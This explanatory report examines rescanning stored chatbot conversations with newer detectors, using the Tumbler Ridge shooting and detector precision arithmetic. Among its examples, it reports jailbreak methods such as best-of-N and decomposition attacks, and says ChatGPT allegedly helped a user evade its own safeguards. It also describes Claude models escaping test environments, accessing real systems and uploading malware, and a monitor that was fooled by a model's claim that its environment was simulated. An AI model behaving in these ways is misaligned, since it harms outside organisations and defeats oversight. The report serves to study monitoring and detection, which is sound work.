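# Rescanning Stored Chatbot Conversations When New Threat Detectors Become Available

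## What rescanning is and how it differs from live monitoring

Companies that run AI chatbots check their users' conversations for signs of violence, child abuse, weapons work and cyberattacks. They keep replacing the software that does this, but many of the conversations that older versions checked remain in storage. Rescanning means running the newer software over those stored conversations to look for dangerous ones that the older software missed.

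Suppose a man talks to a chatbot on three evenings in March. On the first, he complains about the firm that dismissed him. On the second, he asks when guards in office buildings usually change shifts. On the third, he asks how long police take to reach an industrial estate at the edge of a town. The company's detector (any automated test for dangerous content) scores each message separately and flags none of them. In September, the company releases a detector that reads a user's conversations together and would flag the three from March. But the new detector starts with new conversations only. The March conversations are still on the company's servers, and nobody will look at them unless the company also runs the new detector on its stored conversations. The man may have been planning an attack, or he may write crime novels, and neither detector can determine which.

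### The usual path of a conversation

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, have published broadly similar accounts of how they monitor use. A conversation normally leaves a log, which stores the user's prompts and the chatbot's replies, along with account details and times. Some business customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and replies after answering, so it has no archive of them to search.

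Detectors check a conversation while it runs or soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists several kinds. Classifiers are models that sort content into categories such as "threat" and "no threat". Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering, and a company can use one to apply a written policy to a conversation. Hash matching compares a file's short digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, and blocklists hold forbidden items such as words or links. OpenAI runs its classifiers on text, images and audio in real time. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude and can run many at once, each detecting one type of harm, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When one detects a likely attempt to write malware, for example, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, or stop the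 answer.

A flag is a detector's mark that a conversation may break the rules or show danger. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff then read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation, and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. The reviewers may dismiss the case, find a violation, or pass it on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. If a user seems to be planning to harm others, OpenAI sends the conversation to a small team authorized to ban accounts.

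Most cases end with a warning or the loss of the account. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It can act against an account for being used from a country it does not serve, so the figure is not a count of dangerous people. Far fewer cases lead to a referral, in which the company reports a user to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI's stated test for a referral is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Rijo notes that OpenAI did not give a figure for earlier quarters or the number of conversations behind the total.

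Rijo also recounts a case from Brazil in which a 36-year-old farmer allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to talk through killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the police arrested him. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. In Florida, OpenAI's automated system detected a man's detailed plan to murder his former girlfriend, and the company's report to the FBI led to his arrest, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026).

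Providers handle child sexual abuse material separately because US law requires them to report it. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

### Four ways of looking at conversations

The path above begins with live scanning, which means running a detector on a conversation as it happens or shortly after. A company can also look at old conversations in three ways that people tend to confuse in public debate.

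A rescan runs a new or improved detector over stored conversations that an earlier detector examined without flagging or never examined. A re-review applies new criteria to cases already flagged, without searching the rest of the archive. A targeted search looks through stored logs for one named person or event, usually after an incident. In the invented case, only a rescan would find the man's March conversations without a lead. A re-review would miss them because they were never flagged, and a targeted search would find them only after somebody had given the company his name or some other reason to look for him.

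| Act | Whose conversations | How many people | Suspicion beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live scanning | Those of everyone now using the service | All current users | None |
| Rescan | Those of everyone with stored logs, or of a large group such as all users of one model | Up to everyone whose logs still exist, including people who have left the service | None, and an earlier detector may have cleared them |
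| Re-review | Those of users with an old flag | As many as have flags on file | Yes, from the old flag |
| Targeted search | Those of one named person, or of people tied to one event | One or a few | Yes, usually from outside the company |

Live scanning and rescanning both cover people whom nobody suspects, and on a very large scale. Anthropic says its classifiers process trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). The two differ in what the company can still do about a flagged conversation. A live detector can stop a dangerous answer before the user sees it. By the time of a rescan, the user has had the answer for weeks or months, so the company can only act on the account or tell somebody.

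The word "retroactive" causes confusion because it can refer to any of the backward-looking acts. In early 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to apply the company's new safety standards retroactively, which could easily be mistaken for a promise to search all stored conversations. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon explained that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases again and report to the police any that met the new standards. This re-review would not include unflagged conversations. OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm that the company would do it.

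### What can be new

A company has a reason to rescan stored conversations when something has changed since the first check. It may have a better detector, new knowledge of a threat, or a different threshold for reporting.

In the invented case, the detector has improved, but the words in the log are the same as in March. Anyone who read all three evenings together in March could have found them worrying. Real detectors improve in this way quite often. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released a new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

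Describing exactly how one detector is better than another requires four terms. Recall is the share of dangerous conversations that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are dangerous. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are actually dangerous. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations are dangerous, and a detector flags 8 of those 10 along with 100 harmless ones. The base rate is 0.1%, recall is 80%, and the false positive rate is about 1%. Precision is only 8 in 108, or about 7%, because harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones.

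A new detector can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. In June 2026 Anthropic learned of a technique for bypassing the safeguards on its model Fable 5, and trained an improved classifier against it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Recall for that technique went up, and so did the false positive rate. In live use, such a false positive blocks a programmer's request, which the system hands to another model. In a rescan the request is already over, and the same error puts an old, innocent conversation in the queue for review.

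The Fable 5 episode also involved new knowledge of a threat. Someone might discover an attack method, for example, or investigators might learn that a harmless-looking phrase is a code word among people who trade abuse images. Earlier conversations that contain the method or the phrase then take on a meaning that no reader could have seen at the time. The software may need only one more entry on a blocklist to detect them. Anthropic compares outside threat data, such as industry reports, with its own systems. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it gives research into newly found bypass methods as one reason for keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. A company can make a targeted search if the new information identifies a particular account, but if it describes a method that anyone might have used, the company has to do a rescan, which checks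 everybody's logs for that method.

A threshold is the bar that a case must clear before the company reports it. When the company lowers it, facts that fell short last year can justify a call to the police, even though the log and the company's knowledge of the threat haven't changed. In a February 2026 letter to Solomon, OpenAI said that under its new criteria it would refer an account it had banned in June 2025, before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. Its staff had already seen that account. A company can apply a lower threshold to such cases by reopening the files of flagged users. It needs to rescan the archive only when it has a better detector or learns something new about a threat.

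This holds as long as "threshold" means the bar for a referral. Many classifiers produce a score, and the company chooses the score at which a conversation is flagged. If it lowers that cut-off, it in effect has a new detector, with higher recall and a higher false positive rate, which flags conversations that no person has examined. A change in referral criteria can also require new detectors. OpenAI no longer expects a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack before it makes a referral. If a company had built its detectors to look for those details, they would have missed the vaguer conversations that its new criteria cover. OpenAI says that it keeps revising both its detection methods and its escalation criteria, so an outsider may find it hard to tell which change produced a given report.

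### Two borderline cases

Suppose a company collects each day's conversations and runs a detector over them at night. This looks like a small rescan, because the conversations are already in storage and a faster detector has usually cleared them during the day. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that later checks can outperform real-time classifiers because they are free of the limits on speed and computing that come with keeping up with a conversation.

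The nightly run counts as live scanning despite the delay, because it uses the detectors the company had in place on the day of the conversation. A rescan applies a detector that did not exist, or that the company did not use, at the time of the conversation. If the company installs a new detector on Wednesday, running it that night on Wednesday's conversations is live scanning, and running it on the previous month's conversations is rescanning.

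Rescanning is harder to distinguish from live monitoring when a detector reads several weeks of conversations at a time. Some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. For its most capable models, Anthropic therefore uses safeguards that work over "a retained window of usage data", according to its *Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a version for business customers that also analyzes a rolling window of traffic and sends its flags to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in testing that looks for patterns across related interactions, whereas the company's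 existing checks for zero-data-retention customers examine each interaction separately.

With a 30-day window, every detector upgrade automatically causes a partial rescan. On its first night, the new version reads up to 30 days of conversations that took place under the old one. The last of these conversations leaves the window a month later. Rescanning anything older than the window requires a deliberate decision.

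The other borderline case starts with a new conversation. The man from March comes back in October and writes something that the September detector flags, so the system fetches his March conversations and rescans them. This is a targeted search because it opens only one person's old logs, and only after he has come under suspicion. It is unusual only in that the suspicion comes from the company's own detector instead of from the police or the news. OpenAI's reviewers do something close to this by hand when they weigh a flagged exchange against the user's earlier behavior.

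OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also introduces a lighter arrangement. When a conversation contains serious warning signs, a model writes a short factual note about them, called a safety summary. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use it in a later conversation, for example to withhold a detail that would otherwise seem harmless. In the company's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes.

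Saving notes for later use is a form of live scanning, because the model writes each note during the conversation and the system doesn't need to reopen the old log. It can't replace a rescan, since a note exists only if the model detected something at the time. If the model detected nothing in March, there will be no note to check in October, even if the detector has improved.

A company could also drop the requirement for a prior flag and have every new conversation trigger a rereading of that user's whole history. Each rereading would still cover only one person, but within a few weeks the new detector would have gone through the stored logs of every active user, without suspicion against any of them. The result would be a gradual rescan that leaves out only people who have stopped using the service.

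## Old flags under new criteria: ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to the police, and Canada's government has asked it to apply the new criteria to cases it had already flagged. Such a review would have covered her banned account, but probably not the second one she opened after the ban.

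### Two accounts

OpenAI's automated system flagged the first account in June 2025 during ordinary live scanning. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the later lawsuits, as reported in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to report her to the police. Mother Jones (2026) reported that staff debated notifying the police, and that company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not report her to the police.

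The detector flagged the conversations, and people read them. Whether anyone could have foreseen the attack is still disputed, but OpenAI decided not to call the police because of how it applied its threshold, so a better detector would not have changed that decision.

The user opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for recognizing people who return after a ban for violence did not connect the two accounts. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and finally herself. She also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

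O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in her letter to Solomon that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI appears to have run a targeted search, because it had the shooter's name from an outside source. It then gave the account to the police.

Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* quotes a statement the provincial government later made about the first days after the attack. On February 11, OpenAI officials met a provincial representative to discuss opening a Canadian office, as the two sides had arranged weeks earlier. The officials did not mention that the company might hold evidence about the shooting. The next day, OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.

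### What OpenAI changed

Company representatives met Solomon and three other ministers in Ottawa on February 24, and the ministers said afterward that they were "disappointed". Two days later, O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had already made its referral criteria "more flexible".

Both the old and new criteria consider whether a threat is credible and imminent, but they differ in the evidence reviewers need. In June 2025, reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold. Under the new criteria, they can find an imminent risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Suppose a user repeatedly talks about killing former classmates but never names a place, a weapon or a date. A reviewer who must find a plan before reporting the user might only ban them. Under the new criteria, the reviewer can report the user if the conversations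 as a whole suggest that violence is imminent. Mental health and behavioral experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases. O'Leary did not reproduce either version of the criteria, so the public cannot check how much they differ.

She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police "if it were discovered today". To conclude this, the company must have judged the old case by the new criteria. In effect, OpenAI re-reviewed one case when it already knew what the user had gone on to do.

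Live scanning would not discover the account today, because a banned account produces no new messages to flag. New criteria apply to new cases as they arrive, but they apply to a closed case only if somebody reopens it. Nothing in the letter suggests that OpenAI reopened the Tumbler Ridge case before the attack.

Whether it could have done so in time depends on when the criteria changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to help refine them "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force by the autumn of 2025, the company had months to reopen the file before the shooting, but if they took effect in late January, it had days. OpenAI did not give reporters the exact date when they asked, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. Even if the criteria changed early enough, the first revision might not have been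 loose enough to produce a referral, because O'Leary based her conclusion on the company's "continued learnings", which may include lessons from the attack itself.

In the letter, OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, refer distressed users to local help, and improve its detection of banned users who return. It would periodically assess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. O'Leary did not offer to reopen other closed cases or to run adjusted detectors over stored conversations.

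Global News quoted Solomon as saying that OpenAI had given no "detailed plan for how these commitments will be implemented in practice". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called OpenAI's changes "cold comfort" and asked for a national minimum threshold for reporting, arguing that companies could not be trusted to set their own.

### The request to reopen flagged cases

In a video call on March 4, Altman reportedly promised Solomon, at his request, that the company would apply its new standards retroactively. According to Solomon's statement, as carried by the Canadian radio station CKOM, the review would establish whether the company had missed other incidents that it would have referred to the police under the new standards, and would ensure that these were "promptly reported to the RCMP". A minister's request for such a review raises constitutional questions even if it is limited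 to old flags.

Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that the request covered every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year. That period would reach back to March 2025 and include the Tumbler Ridge account. OpenAI has not said how many conversations it flags in a year, and the number may be very large. The company could presumably reopen only the flags for violence and leave out those for spam or fraud, but Solomon did not specify this in his statement. He also mentioned reports only to the RCMP, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would reopen the cases of users in other countries.

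The only public evidence that the re-review took place is a minister's account of a private call with Altman. Solomon told Osman that Altman had said reassessments were already under way. OpenAI would not comment to Osman, and its spokesperson had not specifically confirmed the promise to BetaKit.

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the Canadian government appears to have published a result of the re-review or a count of late referrals. The closest thing to a follow-up came on April 10, when Solomon said that the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report. Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, quoted his promise that "we will get accountability". The institute does not appear to have published that report. Access to the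 protocols would let its experts judge the rules for referrals, but they would also need the case records to find out whether staff had reopened a year of old cases and how many people they then reported.

In April, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, the German broadcaster DW reported.

### The referral figures

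On October 30, 2026, OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter. Rijo pointed out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. The announcement also doesn't show whether any of the referrals began with an old flag.

The dates make it unlikely that many did. If reassessments were under way in early March, most of the resulting referrals would probably have reached the police in the spring, before the period the figure covers. OpenAI's transparency page has figures for January to June, including 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files and 28 emergency requests. These requests are not referrals, because the authorities approached the company.

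OpenAI has also promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The first will cover July to December 2026, so it too will leave out the spring unless the company adds earlier data. According to Rijo, the report will include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to breaking down referrals by country. To show what the re-review achieved, it would need to publish at least how many cases staff reopened and how many of those they referred. The share of reopened cases that led to a referral would also give outsiders a rough measure of how much the new criteria had changed.

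*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes several new safeguards from the same announcement. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, and it will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone. If it ends several chats for that reason, OpenAI may pause the account. All of these measures apply to current conversations and would do nothing about a stored case.

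### What the conversations contained

OpenAI has kept the shooter's logs from the public and the provincial government. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In September, the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce information about its practices and the shooter's interactions with its products. OpenAI asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

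Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from Mark Follman, an editor at Mother Jones, who described the contents of both accounts in a September 2026 article. The Canadian Press noted in *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) that his article does not disclose its sources. Follman told the television network CTV that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. OpenAI declined to answer his questions.

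*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarized Follman's findings. The accounts contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killings, and talk of becoming notorious. The user had also uploaded graphic images of violence. ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but according to Follman it also helped her get around its safeguards. On the day of the attack, she asked when school shootings tend to happen. In November, another media report alleged that ChatGPT had given her advice about weapons accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

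Follman reported that the user told ChatGPT, from the second account, what had happened to the first. If that is right, the second account's log contained a statement linking it to an earlier ban, as well as the violent material. OpenAI's system for recognizing returning users had missed the link, but a detector that analyzed the conversation's meaning might have caught it. However, Follman saw only parts of the history, and he read them knowing about the attack. His account shows that the logs contained alarming passages, but not how they would have compared with the other alarming conversations that OpenAI's reviewers see.

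### What a re-review could have caught

OpenAI could have re-reviewed the first account as soon as it adopted the new criteria, provided it still had the log. Staff would not have needed a new detector or the shooter's name. They would have applied the looser test to a file their colleagues had already debated and, if O'Leary's statement is right, referred the user to the police. If that had happened before February 10, the police would have had a warning about the shooter, based on conversations several months old, though nobody can know what they would have done with it.

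The second account is harder to assess because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a detector ever flagged it. Follman asked the company and got no answer. OpenAI says it was not aware of the account until after the shooting. That could be true if no detector had flagged it, or if a detector had flagged some of the conversations but the case went no further and nobody realized the user was someone they had banned. A re-review of old flags would have reached the second account if a detector had flagged it, but not otherwise.

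A re-review of the first account might still have led to the second, because reviewers who decided to refer the user would have had good reason to look for any other accounts she had. That targeted search, prompted by the company's own suspicion, might have failed, since the automated system had failed to connect the accounts and OpenAI found the second one only after learning her name from the news. The company has not explained what information linked the two accounts, or whether it had that information in 2025.

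If the second account was never flagged, a rescan could have flagged it directly. If OpenAI had released a better detector in January 2026 and run it over stored conversations, it might have flagged the months of violent fantasies that an earlier detector had passed. Live scanning with the same detector would have checked only what she wrote from January on. That might have been enough, since she was still using the account, but the rescan would have given reviewers the earlier conversations at once. Only live scanning could have caught her last exchanges in time, because they took place on the day of the attack.

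A re-review is the obvious first step for a company that has just loosened its referral criteria, since it covers far fewer people than a rescan. The Tumbler Ridge case is good evidence that closed files can include cases the new criteria would treat differently. But it gives little indication of how many there are, because it came to light through a massacre and OpenAI has published nothing about the other closed files.

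A re-review also risks referring harmless people to the police. The people it newly refers will be those whose cases ended without a referral the first time, in some instances after staff had read the conversations and decided against one. Some will be dangerous, as the Tumbler Ridge user was, but others will have written violent fiction or said something in anger a year ago. A looser test will catch more of both groups. Without figures from OpenAI, nobody can say what share are dangerous.

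### The comparison with email

In February, before Solomon's request, University of Ottawa professor Michael Geist told BetaKit that lower, mandatory standards for reporting chatbot users to the police could harm privacy. He argued that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them, and he saw no "significant difference" between that and monitoring a chatbot.

Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, rejected the comparison. She replied that chatbots are "complex systems designed to be agreeable and persuasive", and that this can be deadly in the wrong hands. Unlike an email service, which delivers messages that other people wrote, a chatbot writes half of the conversation and may encourage a user to pursue an idea they would otherwise have dropped.

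Geist's comparison applies most fully to a rescan, which covers people nobody suspects. It applies less to a re-review, where staff may already have read the conversations. But Geist also worried about lower reporting standards, and a re-review under looser criteria applies lower standards to messages people wrote when the old standards were in force.

Mac's reply is a strong argument for controlling what a chatbot tells users during a conversation, but a weaker one for searching old conversations, because by then the chatbot's answers have already had any effect they would have. If a chatbot can draw a user further into a violent idea, a company reviewing an old case needs to read the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages, and so do the police. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer in the 2026 Brazilian case complained that OpenAI had given investigators his client's queries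 without ChatGPT's answers.

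## What a better detector finds in old logs, and how often it is wrong

A rescan can find threats that an earlier detector missed, but most of the conversations it flags will probably be harmless. Dangerous conversations are so rare that even a tiny false positive rate across a whole archive produces far more false flags than true ones.

### An invented archive

The numbers in this example are invented, because no company has published the figures needed to do the calculation for a real archive. In this example, a company holds 500 million chats from the past year, and 500 of them contain real threats, a base rate of one in a million. The old detector caught 250 of those threats. The new detector catches 80% of the other 250 and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless chats.

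The new detector therefore finds 200 threats that the company had missed. It also flags about 50,000 harmless chats, or 0.01% of 500 million. Precision is 200 in 50,200, or about 0.4%. Reviewers would open about 250 chats for every real threat, and at five minutes a chat, the full review would take more than 4,000 hours.

To reduce the number of flagged conversations to review, the company adds a slower check, such as a language model that reads each one in full. If this check keeps 90% of the true hits and 1% of the false ones, it leaves 180 threats and about 500 harmless chats. Precision rises to about 26%, and reviewers can read everything in under 60 hours. The company still misses 70 of the 250 threats, including 20 that the detector found but the slower check rejected.

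This improvement depends on the slower check making different mistakes from the detector. If the detector wrongly flags a crime story because it reads like a plan, the language model may flag it too. If the slower check let through 10% of the false hits instead of 1%, about 5,000 harmless chats would remain and precision would be 3.5%.

The 80% figure is also too high for a rescan, because the old detector presumably caught the obvious threats and missed the harder ones. Suppose the new detector catches 400 of the 500 threats, or 80%, including all 250 that the old one caught. It then finds only 150 of the 250 missed threats, or 60%. A company that measured recall on a mixture of easy and hard cases would overestimate how many more threats a rescan could find.

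The company could instead rescan only chats that already have a flag. If the old detector also wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless chats, its flags cover 250 threats and about 50,000 harmless chats, so about one flagged chat in 200 is a threat. The new detector is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless chat if the old one did. If it flags 1% of these harmless chats and 80% of the threats, it flags 500 harmless chats and 200 threats, and precision is 29% even without the slower check. But this search finds none of the 250 threats that the old detector missed. It only helps to sort old flags, as in the re-review that Canada's government requested from OpenAI.

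If the company deletes all but the newest twelfth of the year's chats, it can search only about 42 million chats, containing about 21 missed threats. The detector and the slower check together find about 15 of those threats, compared with 180 in the full year's chats, and wrongly flag about 42 harmless chats. Precision stays at 26% because deletion removes dangerous and harmless chats in the same proportion.

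| Search | Chats searched | Missed threats found | Harmless chats flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole archive, detector alone | 500 million | 200 | 50,000 | 0.4% |
| Whole archive, detector and slower check | 500 million | 180 | 500 | 26% |
| Old flags only, detector alone | About 50,000 | None (200 known threats flagged again) | 500 | 29% |
| Newest twelfth, detector and slower check | 42 million | 15 | 42 | 26% |

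### Measured performance

Researchers often test detectors at much higher false positive rates than the invented rate of 0.01%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. Some transcripts contained decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Most of the set-ups caught between 78% and 96% of these attacks when allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

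A monitor given only the current message caught 78%, while one given the whole conversation so far caught 96%. In the invented case of the man from March, the September detector had the same advantage over its predecessor.

At a 10% false positive rate, the monitor would be unusable on the invented archive. It would flag 50 million harmless chats, and even if it found all 250 missed threats, only one flag in 200,000 would be right. A company could require a higher score before flagging a chat, but the monitor would then miss more threats. Pramod and colleagues caution that their results don't show the monitors are ready for real traffic. The study's transcripts are also synthetic, with a single language model writing the agents' messages and simulating the tools.

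Their monitors had particular trouble with refusals. With most of the models tested, the monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the user's requests became harmful. The researchers counted these flags as errors because the agent had done nothing harmful. Some of these flags might be useful in a search for people planning violence, since a chatbot's refusal doesn't show that the user has dropped the idea.

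*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates detectors for eight kinds of chatbot reply that could harm users psychologically, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for friends. The best system, developed at Microsoft, uses a lightweight classifier to pick out suspicious replies and a language model to judge them. On replies that a person had labeled, its precision was 86% and its recall was 76%. But the researchers deliberately chose a test set with many positive examples, so precision would be much lower in an archive where only one chat in a million was dangerous.

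They also ran the system on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with older GPT models, and it flagged 1.5% of them. Many of the flags may have been correct, since these behaviors are presumably much more common than threats of violence, but the researchers gave no precision figure for WildChat.

### Tests on older conversations

No company appears to have published a test of a newer detector on its users' older conversations. A good test would run the old and new detectors on the same stored chats and have people label some of the chats that neither flagged, to find what both missed.

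The nearest equivalent is another experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, who ran their detectors on conversations with the companion chatbot Replika from 2021 and 2023 that 1,038 people had posted on Reddit. After checking 100 flags by hand, they estimated a precision of about 76% for the full system and 38% for the lightweight classifier alone. On their own test data, the figures were 86% and 76%, so the lightweight classifier's precision fell by half.

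The conversations' age may not be the main reason, since users had chosen which excerpts to post, and many contained role-play, which the researchers had left out of the training data. The estimates are also very uncertain because they are based on only 100 checked flags. The researchers could not measure recall because they had labeled only replies that the detectors flagged. Above all, they were looking for harmful behavior by a chatbot, whereas finding dangerous users requires judging what people intend.

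Anthropic has searched a much larger set of old transcripts, but these came from tests of its own models. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to a real organization's systems. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the access.

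In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the July review had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan checked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

The search was about as large as the one in the invented example, but its first scan flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, almost 200 times the invented rate of 0.01%. Finding the known incidents again was a useful check, although the company may have designed the search with those incidents in mind. The fourth incident also shows that a search can fail because it leaves out relevant transcripts, since even a better detector would not have found the incident in July without being run on them.

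Anthropic also tried some of its newer monitors on the three incidents from July. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. A monitor designed to catch sabotage and reckless behavior flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it classified them as permitted after the model repeatedly wrote that its environment was a simulation. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The monitor would have flagged the other two incidents. Anthropic ran this trial only on transcripts it knew to be bad, so it could not measure a false positive rate.

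Searching for a model's misbehavior is also easier to justify than searching for a user's. The transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests, and a false positive took some reviewing time but did not expose anyone's private writing or close an account, so the company could examine 9.2 million transcripts in detail. It could also question the models afterward. To see whether different evidence changed a model's behavior, it could restart the model from the middle of a transcript, which it cannot do with a user.

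### Why old conversations are harder

Users' slang and code words change, and so does the way chatbots write. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe searching test transcripts for cases where a model refused to continue. They began with the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". When they read the transcripts, they found clear refusals with none of these words, because models phrase refusals differently, especially from one generation to the next. Hash matching largely avoids this problem because it doesn't need to interpret language.

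Chatbots also change over time. An older one may have had weaker safety filters or a shorter memory, so an answer that would be alarming today may have been routine then. Dubois and colleagues advise anyone who analyzes chatbot logs to find out which filters and hidden instructions were in use and how much of the conversation the model could take into account. Doing this for a year-old log requires good records of past versions.

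Some of the context may be gone by the time of the rescan. The man from March might have told the chatbot in February that he was writing a crime novel, and later deleted that chat. The September detector would scan only his questions about guards and police response times. During a live conversation, the chatbot could ask him why he wanted to know. A reviewer who wrote to him six months later would get an answer that was hard to check. If he was dangerous, the reviewer's message would also warn him.

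A company also tends to tune a detector on recent conversations. It might choose a cut-off score at which one flag in ten is correct for this month's chats, but at the same cut-off, only one flag in a hundred might be correct for last year's. Akpinar and colleagues warn that the link between a score and a probability depends on the data, and that nobody should assume it will hold for real traffic.

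The company can check part of this before it searches the whole archive. In the invented example, running the new detector on a random 1% of the chats, or 5 million, would produce about 500 false flags and find two real threats. That would be enough to estimate the false positive rate and how much work a full rescan would create. But the company would learn almost nothing about recall, because the sample would contain only two or three missed threats.

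### Building a detector from one case

If a company uses an attacker's log to build a detector for similar logs after a notorious attack, it can't tell from that single case which details distinguish an attacker from other users. A detector trained on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's logs might flag students and journalists who ask about school shootings, as she reportedly did. It might also miss a case like that of the Brazilian farmer, whose alleged target was his own son.

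Testing such a detector on the case it was built from would make it look better than it is. A better test is to leave out each known case in turn, build the detector from the others, and check whether it finds the omitted case. With only a few known attackers, the result would still be very uncertain.

Pramod and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested monitors on decomposition attacks and on prompt injections, in which malicious instructions reach an agent through something it reads, such as an email. They measured how reliably each monitor ranked harmful transcripts above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor that judged the overall intent of the conversation scored 0.96 on decomposition attacks but only 0.52 on prompt injections.

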